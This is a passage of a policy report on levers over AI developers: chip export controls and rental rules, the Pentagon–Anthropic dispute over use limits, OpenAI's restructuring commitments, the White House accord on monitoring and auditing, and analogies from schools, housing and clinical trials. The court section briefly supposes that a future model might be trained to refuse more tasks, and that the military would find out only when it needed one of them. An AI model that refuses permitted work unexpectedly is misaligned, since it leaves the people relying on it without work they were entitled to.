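Developers need chips, so the proposal passes the first test. The second is less clear, because a developer keeps the chips it already has. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 100,000 chips can complete 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about 29 days. A developer that owned that many could train a regulated model without buying any more. Refusing it new chips would hurt it mainly over the following years, as rivals with newer chips trained larger models. The threat of refusal would therefore help the authority win lasting cooperation, but it would do little to stop a dangerous training run planned for next week.

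Developers can also rent chips, and Google designs its own, so a condition on Nvidia's sales alone would leave large gaps. Belfield adds that his proposals would matter much less if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for big data centres.

### How chip controls on China have worked

The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Those controls are the best available evidence on whether officials can track chips and whether they are willing to withhold them.

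Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, over allegations that it had helped smuggle restricted chips to China. According to a New York Times account summarised by Lau and colleagues, the agents stopped after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

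On 23 November 2026 the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Less than four weeks earlier, the Times had reported that US officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Agents had evidently thought the company worth investigating long before that, so detection wasn't the slowest step.

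In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the US government agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records released by a House committee chairman. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

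The records show that the government kept good track of who was asking for what, but also how hard it is to keep refusing licenses for a product when its maker is rich, politically well connected and losing sales. A defender of the approvals could say that a licensing system exists to allow some sales.

### Renting restricted chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't say whether renting counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as new data centres there served Chinese customers.

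The department released a rule against this on 16 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a company from China or another restricted country with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a standard measure of chip power. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

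The rule's main features, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains them, are:

- data centres that share work count as one;
- renting through an intermediary counts, and so does renting by a foreign subsidiary of a restricted company;
- chips already in a data centre need a new authorisation if the owner later starts serving restricted customers above the limit;
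- suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and treat missing answers as a warning sign.

At the same speed as before, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The limit should therefore keep a restricted company from training a frontier model on chips rented at one site. It does little to restrict research, since the same 750 chips would finish an experiment of 10^21 operations in under an hour. The approvals allowed much more computing power than the rental limit does. If Tencent's 150,000 chips match the H200, they amount to 200 times that limit.

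The rule may be open to the same challenge as the order against Fable 5, since the department had long advised that remote use was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the department had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Yet the department now maintains that its 2023 rule already banned such rentals, which will surprise data-centre owners who relied on the earlier advice. The department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

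### Using chips on domestic developers

Detection is the hard part of stopping smugglers, but an American developer would find it much harder than Megaspeed to hide its chips. Its data centres are on American soil, its electricity supplier knows how much power they use, and inspectors wouldn't need another country's permission to visit.

The other problems would remain. If a condition covered only purchases, developers would rent chips instead, as Chinese companies did, and the department took three years to respond with a rule. A domestic scheme should therefore cover rented computing from the start and borrow the November rule's most useful feature, a duty that stays with the chip after the sale. For instance, a data centre might need a new authorisation before letting a developer use its chips for a training run above a compute threshold.

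The government already makes one small bargain of this kind, giving American companies easier access to chips abroad in return for information. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with US headquarters that report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Officials could ask for more in those reports, such as the size of each training run. Data centres inside the US need no export licence for their chips, so Congress would probably have to create the power to impose similar conditions on them.

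The most doubtful part is whether an authority would be willing to refuse. American officials worry about falling behind China, and many of them would see cutting off an American developer for skipping a test as helping a rival. A developer that had seen the government approve 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers might reasonably put w quite low. A smaller penalty would be more believable, such as delaying the developer's next delivery by a month for each month its test results were late.

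### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two use limits

Governments can also set terms when they buy AI. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War, used its position as a customer to try to remove a developer's use limits.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own versions, called Claude Gov, and that July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed many uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human deciding to.

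Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The limits were promises by the customer. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

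Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use might still be one nobody had considered. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed on 9 January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow any lawful use.

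The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it still refused, he would shut it out of work with the government and its partners and declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

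Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no defence contractor could do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. In early March the Pentagon sent formal notices under two laws.

### Why two courts disagreed

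Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law sends disputes to a different one.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Decision | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might restrict Claude |
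| Late November | Designation blocked | Designation in force; request for a rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures that Anthropic challenged. The government had relied on the claim that Anthropic kept hidden access to Claude once the military had installed it, but later backed away from this. Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after blacklisting it, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

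The Washington judges considered a narrower question, and the majority held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic had said that it builds restrictions into Claude, so in the majority's view the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more and block work the military considered necessary. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law.

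Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a contractor that enforces its limits openly and honestly is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems to fit the facts Lin described better, because a saboteur relies on the buyer not knowing, whereas a buyer who sees a supplier's limits in the contract can go elsewhere. The majority's worry is stronger for future versions of Claude, because Anthropic could train a model to refuse more tasks and the Pentagon might find out only when it needed one of them.

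Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026) reports its argument that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are thin evidence for this prediction. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their defence work, but the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

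### What the Pentagon's leverage achieved

The contract alone gave the Pentagon little leverage. It was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.2% of the $47 billion revenue run rate Anthropic stated in May. The ban on contractors was far more serious. Amazon, for example, is a defence contractor that also sells Anthropic's models and rents computing power to it. If Amazon had been forced to choose between the two and had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have had trouble replacing Amazon.

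Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It still didn't give in. On 19 November, with one designation in force, it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The sale suggests that investors did not expect the blacklisting to ruin the company.

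The Pentagon could only partly do without Claude. It had other suppliers, but it wanted Anthropic to keep providing the model for up to six months while it switched. By August the government was discussing uses of Mythos in several sensitive areas.

The pressure did not change Anthropic's terms, but the Pentagon could still get what it wanted by buying from companies that accepted "all lawful uses". Other developers have also now seen the consequences refusing can have. A developer's self-imposed use limit is weak when the customer is a government that can buy elsewhere and punish the developer for refusing.

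### The same tool for the opposite purpose

Hegseth needed only a memo to put his clause into every Pentagon AI contract. A different secretary could use the same method to require that suppliers let external evaluators test each model 30 days before the military uses it, keep logs, and report incidents within 72 hours. The government can use its purchasing power to add limits as readily as to remove them, and a new administration may want the opposite of what this one wants. A Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon is one attempt to use contracts for oversight.

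Purchasing has advantages over regulation as a way to impose conditions on AI developers. The government can refuse to buy a model without showing that it is dangerous. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but she objected to the punishment that went beyond that choice. An authority that wants its conditions to survive in court should state them before bidding starts, apply them to every supplier, and respond to a refusal by buying elsewhere.

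Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist on its terms or switch suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help with a switch. It is a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a supermarket.

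A contract condition also binds only developers that want the contract. A developer that sells mostly to businesses can decline, as Anthropic did, and could also decline a condition that required more safety testing. Governments would have more leverage if they agreed on common terms, because a developer that refused would lose hospitals, schools and ministries in many countries as customers at once.

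### OpenAI's restructuring and California

A company sometimes needs a government's consent to change its structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have sued to block the change. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had similar powers.

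OpenAI badly needed to restructure. Investors had promised it billions of dollars on the understanding that it would, and SoftBank could cut its investment if OpenAI hadn't done so by the end of the year. OpenAI also couldn't avoid needing California's consent by moving its offices, because its charitable assets would have remained under the state's supervision. Bonta had less need to hurry, although a state that wants to keep a large employer has some reason not to wait too long.

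In October 2025 Bonta announced that he wouldn't oppose the plan. In return, OpenAI made several commitments:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the company and appoint its directors.
- On safety and security, directors would consider only the company's mission and ignore shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's safety committee could require precautions, and even halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit.
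- OpenAI would stay in California.

These commitments specify who decides and on what grounds. If OpenAI disbanded the committee or took away its power over releases, Bonta could try to enforce the agreement in court, and he can investigate the Foundation under his general authority over charities. But the commitments don't let him test a model or stop a release himself. If the committee approved a dangerous model after an honest discussion, OpenAI would not have broken them. He would also find it hard to prove that a director had considered profit, since few directors would write that down.

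The commitment on directors' motives could still matter if a subpoena turned up messages about beating a rival to market. But Bonta did not need the agreement to bring the claims reported from his November lawsuit against OpenAI.

An authority has the most leverage just before it grants an approval. Once OpenAI had its new structure, reversing it would have harmed investors who had relied on Bonta's decision. He could have kept more leverage by asking for continuing duties that an official can check, such as sending his office the committee's decisions on each frontier model within ten days. Authorities will have other opportunities, because developers need permits for data centres and their power connections, and sometimes approval for mergers.

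### The White House accord

An authority can also simply ask companies to adopt controls. On 29 September 2026, President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all three.

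The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed | What would let outsiders check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, fee and instructions |
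| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place | The text of the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have a board committee review compliance | A signed statement of what it reviewed and found |

The dates are an improvement because a journalist can ask on 1 January who the auditor is. The third column is a suggestion, though, and only the announcement is among the company promises the White House described. A company could hire an auditor, give it a narrow task and keep the report secret without missing a deadline. The wording about the board is weaker still because it states only an aim, which a company would miss if its committee first met in March.

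### How companies kept earlier pledges

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on matters such as testing and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little above half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

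The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would have scored zero, so the results can't show how many promises the companies broke. For an authority, undisclosed compliance is nearly as bad as a broken promise, because a company loses nothing by breaking a promise if nobody outside can tell.

An older case from the chemical industry suggests what happens then. After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care and promised to improve their environmental performance. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies and found that members had improved more slowly. The programme had no explicit penalties, and some companies apparently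 joined for the reputation without doing the work. AI developers are fewer and get more scrutiny, which may make them more careful. But two months after OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, it offered most of them much less.

### Making a broken pledge visible and costly

Each signatory could publish its auditor's name, the questions it asked the auditor to answer, and the auditor's own summary. The task force could keep a public page showing which companies have met which deadlines. Neither step would need a new law. The auditor's independence would still matter, since a company can choose a lenient auditor.

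Missing a date should also have consequences for the company. The easiest way to arrange this is for companies to copy the accord's steps into their safety frameworks. California can already penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the moral promise would become a legal one, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that falsely claimed to have met the accord's terms could also be sued for deceiving customers or, if it is publicly traded, investors. Liability in those suits depends on a false claim, so a company that openly admitted missing a date would probably avoid it.

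Government purchasing could put more money at stake. Federal agencies could refuse to buy AI from companies unless their auditors had confirmed that the four layers were working. Trump could order this without Congress, much as he ordered agencies to stop using Claude. But a company with little federal business could easily ignore the rule, and the government would have to be willing to give up a model it wanted. If most signatories missed the December deadline for hiring an auditor, agencies would have very few models to buy, and officials would probably extend the deadline.

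## How schools and towns were made to follow distribution rules

Governments have only begun to write rules on who gets access to AI models, but they have spent decades regulating which children schools admit and which homes towns allow. Like AI developers, schools and towns often run their own affairs, and some would rather keep certain people out. In England, an official corrects a school's admission rules when somebody complains. Chile stopped most schools from choosing their pupils. Towns in New Jersey and California keep full control over building only while they have a valid plan for their share of new housing.

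### English schools: correcting decisions one by one

Many English state schools write their own admission rules, including academies, which the government funds but local councils don't run. Every year these schools publish their admission number (the places in their entry year) and their criteria for ranking applicants if too many apply. Both must comply with the School Admissions Code, a national rulebook whose current version dates from September 2021, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway.

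Anyone who thinks a school's rules break the Code can object to the Schools Adjudicator, a national official. Oratory Primary School's *Objections to the Schools Adjudicator* (2026) lists some exceptions. For instance, nobody can object to a selective school's lawful selection of pupils or to a school's decision to keep or raise its own admission number.

The adjudicator's rulings apply to one school at a time. In June, the adjudicator upheld an objection against an academy in Buckinghamshire (Office of the Schools Adjudicator, *Royal Latin School*, 2026), but another school with the same fault could keep its rules until somebody noticed the fault. The adjudicator's office also handles requests to change published rules and disputes over whether a school must admit a particular child (*Annual Report*, 2025).

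Schools that can't use unfair admission criteria can still refuse children by claiming to be full. Schools Week reports that councils told the adjudicator some academies capped their numbers "purely" to refuse children who applied during the school year, which kept some children out of class for weeks. Other schools argued that they couldn't meet the needs of children with disabilities. One council-maintained school refused to enrol a child even after it was ordered to, and became the first such school to face government intervention over a refusal.

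Parliament responded with the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*. The Act will let the adjudicator set a new admission number after upholding an objection to the old one. It will also let councils order an academy to admit a child, as they already can with other schools, instead of having to ask the government to step in. In June 2026 the power over academies was not yet in force, and the adjudicator's new power was in force only for limited purposes. Since 29 June, schools and councils have had a duty to cooperate on planning places, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson.

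Rulings on individual schools can't show how closely a school's pupils resemble the children who live nearby. A school could follow every ruling and still admit few poor children, because some schools can lawfully select by ability, and a school that favours nearby families may be in an expensive area. The adjudicator can correct an unlawful criterion or help a particular child get a place, but has much less influence over the mix of pupils that lawful criteria produce.

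### Chile: taking the decision over

Chile funds private schools through vouchers, a fixed sum of public money for each pupil. In 2015, 55% of pupils attended voucher schools, 36% public schools, and 9% private schools that took no vouchers. Schools often restricted admission, and selective ones accepted only better-off children, according to *A New National School Assignment System Strengthening School Choice in Chile* (2018).

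The School Inclusion Law of May 2015 ended this for public and voucher schools. It also began to phase out the fees that many voucher schools charged on top of the voucher. Families now rank the schools they want on a government website, and a computer program assigns the places:

1. The program considers each child for the family's first choice.
2. If a school has too many applicants, the program provisionally keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Siblings of current pupils get priority, for example, as do disadvantaged children for up to 15% of places. A lottery breaks ties.
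3. The program considers each rejected child for the next school on the family's list. The child can displace someone who holds a provisional place there but has a lower priority or a worse lottery number.
4. The program repeats this until no rejected child has a school left to try, and the provisional places become final.

Parents can safely rank their favourite school first, because a child it rejects still competes on equal terms for the second choice. Schools can no longer turn away a poor child by interviewing the parents or losing an application. Voucher schools could leave the system by giving up public money, as could families by paying for a private school.

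Congress hoped that the law would reduce segregation between rich and poor pupils. Kutscher, Nath and Urzúa (2020), in *Centralized Admission Systems and School Segregation*, tested whether it did. They followed about 250,000 ninth-graders a year in 346 municipalities from 2015 to 2019, and counted a pupil as poor if the mother had not finished high school. For each municipality they calculated the Duncan index, a standard measure of segregation:

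D = ½ × Σ |Pⱼ/P − Nⱼ/N|

P is the number of poor pupils in the municipality and Pⱼ the number at school j. N and Nⱼ are the same counts for all other pupils. The index is 0 if every school has the same mix and 1 if no school has both groups. It equals the share of poor pupils who would have to change schools to even out the mix.

The government introduced the system in one region in 2016, four in 2017, nine in 2018 and Santiago in 2019. The researchers could therefore compare changes in segregation between regions that had the system and regions still waiting for it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of national trends that affect both groups equally.

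On average, the reform changed the index by about −0.001, which is tiny compared with the average municipality's score of 0.25, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. But segregation rose where private schools outside the system were common, and the researchers attribute much of this to better-off families moving their children into those schools. It also rose where rich and poor families already lived further apart.

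A small example shows how families who leave can cancel the effect of a fair lottery. Suppose a town has two schools, 100 poor pupils and 100 others. One school has 70 poor pupils and 30 others, and the other has the reverse, so the index is 0.4. A lottery then gives both schools 50 of each, and the index falls to 0. If 40 of the better-off pupils now leave for a private school, 20 from each of the two schools, the index is:

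D = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.3| + |0.5 − 0.3| + |0 − 0.4|) = 0.4

The town is as segregated as before, although neither of the original schools has turned anyone away.

The study covers only the first few years, so it may understate the long-run effect. Only about half of eighth-graders in the participating regions used the system to choose a ninth-grade school, and Santiago joined too late to affect the results. Schools were also still phasing out fees. But the early results suggest that an authority may not get the outcome it wants even when it controls the decision.

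### New Jersey: letting towns decide on conditions

In the 1970s, the township of Mount Laurel refused to zone land for 36 affordable homes, and local residents sued. New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that towns may not use zoning to rule out housing for people on low and moderate incomes, and that each town must allow its fair share. Many towns ignored or fought the ruling. In 1983 the court added the builder's remedy, which lets a builder sue if a town has not met its obligation and rejects a project that includes affordable homes. A judge can then let the project go ahead despite the town's zoning.

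A town can protect itself from such lawsuits by getting a plan approved. From 1987 to 1999 a state council calculated how many homes each town had to plan for, but courts struck down its next set of figures and enforcement lapsed. For a time, rich towns could also pay to avoid building the homes, according to *Exclusionary Zoning Policy Design Lessons From the Mount Laurel Decisions*. In 2015 the Supreme Court put judges back in charge of enforcement.

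Many more towns then filed plans. In the ten years from 2015, 349 towns took part. A 2024 law set a fixed formula for each town's share. By May 2026, 423 towns had filed plans and 401 had passed the final local laws to carry them out, according to *FSHC Webinar To Detail Impact of NJ’s Landmark New Affordable Housing Law* from Fair Share Housing Center, which campaigns for the policy. About three dozen towns led by Montvale sued to stop the 2024 law, but courts have rejected eight challenges to it, The Jersey Vindicator reports.

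It is harder to tell how many extra homes the policy has produced. Regional Plan Association's *Key Findings*, from a planning group that supports the system, compares permits for apartments before and after 2015:

| Type of town | 2007–2014 | 2015–2022 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed a valid plan | 40,100 | 85,600 | 113% |
| Owed a plan but didn't file a valid one | 5,300 | 11,900 | 125% |
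| Cities with no duty to plan for new affordable homes | about 34,800 | 71,800 | 106% |

The economic recovery probably explains a large part of the increase in permits, though the association credits court enforcement with much of it. The earlier period included a deep recession, and permits also doubled in the cities with no duty to plan for new homes.

To separate the two causes, the association compared New Jersey with Long Island, a suburban part of New York State where towns have no such duty. Long Island permitted 1.4 apartments per 1,000 residents in the earlier period and only 1.7 in the later one, while New Jersey towns without a valid plan permitted 13.5 in the later period. A recovery alone evidently doesn't produce many apartments where towns are free to refuse them. But those New Jersey towns had already permitted 6.9 per 1,000 before 2015, when enforcement was weak. That was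 about five times Long Island's rate, so some of the gap must have another cause.

In *Have Mount Laurel Obligations Made New Jersey Housing More Affordable?*, written for a free-market institute, Sorens (2025) found no effect in earlier periods. He built a "synthetic" New Jersey by averaging other states, weighted so that the result resembled the real one, and compared building permits in the two. The real state built no more than the synthetic one while the council's figures applied, and mostly no less after enforcement lapsed. But about two-thirds of his synthetic New Jersey for 1985 to 1999 was Massachusetts, which by his own account also has a builder's remedy. If the remedy worked equally well in both states, his comparison would show little effect. Sorens also accepts that New Jersey built a lot from 2015 to 2020, when judges were enforcing the rule.

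An official in Medford told residents in July 2026 that the only housing developments coming to the town were those it needed to meet its affordable housing obligation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Statewide, Fair Share Housing Center credits the policy with more than 75,000 affordable homes in 50 years, or about 1,500 a year. New Jersey now publishes counts of completed homes, but towns supply the figures, some have a backlog, and the state doesn't certify them, according to the New Jersey Department of Community Affairs' *Municipal Reporting on Trust Funds and Completed Affordable Housing Units*.

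### California: approved plans and missing homes

Since 1969, California has required every city and county to plan for housing. The state's housing department, HCD, sets a target for each region, and regional councils divide it among their members. The targets rose sharply in the current round. Beverly Hills, for example, had to plan for 3,104 homes, up from three in the last round.

A city without an approved plan can't use its zoning to reject a project that has enough affordable homes. This version of the builder's remedy dates from 1990, but the state only began enforcing it in 2022, according to GlobeSt (2024). By May 2024, developers had filed more than 150 such projects.

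Some cities resisted by working slowly. The California State Auditor's *Increased Support Is Critical for Local Jurisdictions to Complete Timely Housing Plans* (2026) found that 30% of cities and counties submitted the first draft of their housing plans after the deadline. The median review took 387 days, up from 171 in the previous round. The auditor blamed new legal requirements as well as local opposition, so not every late city was stalling.

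Other cities refused to process developers' applications. La Cañada Flintridge refused to process one for about 80 homes and claimed that its plan had taken effect earlier than it had. A court ordered the city to process the application. The city appealed but dropped the case rather than post a required $14 million bond, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Builder's Remedy Legal Alert* (2025).

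Such a bond may persuade a city more than a fine would. Huntington Beach, a city of nearly 200,000 people, was more than four years late with its plan when a judge ordered it to pay $160,000 in May 2026, with further fines rising to $50,000 a month. The highest rate works out to about $3 per resident a year, which some might willingly pay to keep apartments out. Under the builder's remedy, a city loses control over what developers build and can't regain it by paying.

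The pressure led more local governments to adopt valid housing plans. In March 2024, 215 of California's 539 cities and counties had none, according to The Real Deal's *About 40% of CA cities still vulnerable to builder’s remedy projects* (2024). By July 2026, more than 95% had one, according to California HCD's *No more excuses* (2026), which announced lawsuits against five of the remaining cities.

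Construction hardly changed. The legislature estimated in 2019 that California needed 180,000 new homes a year. From 2019 to 2024, cities and counties permitted about 126,000 a year, and builders completed about 95,000. The state approved many plans only near the end of this period or later, so these figures don't measure the plans' eventual effect. More recently, *Almost nowhere in California is building enough housing. Here's why* (Christopher, 2026) reports that builders still complete just over 100,000 homes a year, while the current targets add up to 312,500. Only five places are on course to meet their targets for all four income groups.

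Cities say they can zone land but can't make anyone build on it. HCD agrees that interest rates, land prices and construction costs affect how much gets built. Supporters of more building reply that cities control fees, zoning and the speed of permits. The figures support both sides, since cities permitted far fewer homes than the state needed and builders completed only about three-quarters of those permitted.

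A 2017 law ties a city's powers to results instead of plans. If a city is halfway through its planning period and has not permitted half of its target for certain income groups, it must fast-track most apartment projects that meet conditions on affordability and wages. All but four of the 212 places in Southern California that reached the halfway point in 2026 had fallen short. Yet developers have used the law to get approval for only 27,961 homes since 2018, or about 1% of the current target each year. Developers say the conditions make most projects unprofitable.

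Developers also use the builder's remedy to bargain, so it can lead to some housing even if the original project is never built. Saratoga, a wealthy city near San Jose, faced more than 20 builder's remedy proposals before the state approved its plan. The Real Deal reports that one developer offered to cut a project from 231 homes to 64 and withdraw its builder's remedy application if the city approved the smaller version.

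### Which tactics changed results

| | Correcting decisions (England) | Taking them over (Chile) | Making autonomy conditional (New Jersey and California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people resisted | Schools capped places or refused a child | Families moved to private schools | Towns sued, delayed plans or ignored applications |
| What changed in procedure | Individual schools' rules | Schools lost the choice of pupils | Most towns now have plans |
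| What changed in practice | Some children got places | No average fall in segregation in the early years | More apartments in New Jersey, partly because of the recovery; little change in California |

Conditional autonomy was most effective at getting plans written. Towns that had ignored their duties for years produced them once they stood to lose control over zoning. The state didn't have to find every violation, because builders had a financial reason to look for them. Conditional autonomy probably also led to more apartments in New Jersey after 2015, but nobody has measured how many.

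Chile's takeover changed decisions most completely because schools no longer made them. It did not reduce segregation on average because the government controlled only part of the system. In England, corrections help the people who complain, which may be enough if the aim is to treat each applicant lawfully.

### What carries over to AI developers

Like a popular school, a developer with a powerful cybersecurity model has more applicants than it will accept and good reasons to refuse some of them. A law could entitle every hospital that meets certain security conditions to use the model.

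A hospital that the developer refused could complain to an adjudicator. English parents know when a school has rejected their child and can read its criteria, but a developer can put a customer in a lower access tier without explaining why. The law would therefore have to make the developer publish its criteria and give written reasons. The developer might also say it had no spare computing power, much as some academies cap their places. The adjudicator would then need the power to set the number of customers. Parliament has only just given England's schools adjudicator a similar power over school places.

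The authority could instead allocate access itself, as US officials partly did when they approved a list of organisations for Anthropic's Mythos 5. This would be easier to organise than Chile's system because there are so few frontier developers. But officials would have to vet applicants, since a lottery wouldn't screen out those who can't be trusted with a hacking tool. Rejected applicants might use a developer outside the scheme or download an open-weight model.

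Conditional autonomy would need the most adjustment. Copied directly, the builder's remedy would take away a developer's right to refuse customers if it had no approved access plan. An attacker with a hacking model could do much more harm than an unwanted apartment block. For a dangerous model, the penalty should instead stop the developer from adding new customers until its plan is approved. The developer would lose money every day, which would give it a reason to finish the plan, and access to the model would stay limited.

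Medford can't leave New Jersey, but an AI developer can decline to offer its model in a small country whose rules it dislikes. A market as large as the EU is harder to give up. Builders can see which towns are breaking the rules because town councils generally vote in public and publish their zoning, whereas a hospital can't see whom an AI developer has refused.

Pupils in a classroom and houses on a street are easy to count. An authority could also count the hospitals with access to a model and the days each one waited for it, as long as it checked that they got the full version. Compliance with evaluation requirements is harder to measure, because a safety framework or a filed test report is more like a housing plan than a house. California shows that nearly every city can have an approved plan while construction barely changes. However, a developer controls most of the steps between its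 safety plan and what it actually does, while a city can fairly blame interest rates for some of its missing homes.

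## How drug sponsors, carmakers and banks were made to comply

Drug sponsors, carmakers and banks resemble AI developers more than schools and towns do, because they run their own tests or controls and officials rely on what they report. Many clinical trial sponsors ignored a duty to publish results, Volkswagen programmed cars to cheat on an emissions test, and Wells Fargo's staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Researchers or journalists exposed each of these failures before the responsible regulator dealt with it.

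### Clinical trials: a daily fine that nobody has paid

A sponsor is the company, university or public body that starts and controls a clinical trial. If sponsors publish only their successes, doctors will think that treatments work better than they do. A 2007 US law therefore requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. The law exempts the earliest phase of testing, and sponsors can get extra time, for instance if the product is not yet on the market.

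For ten years people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A detailed rule that took effect in January 2017 settled most of the disagreement, and the first results under it were due a year later.

The statute, published on govinfo, allows an initial fine of up to $10,000. If the sponsor hasn't posted the results within 30 days of being notified, it can owe up to $10,000 more for each additional day. Inflation adjustments have since raised the daily maximum to $14,724 per study, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could owe 335 daily fines of $14,724, or about $4.9 million, for a single trial.

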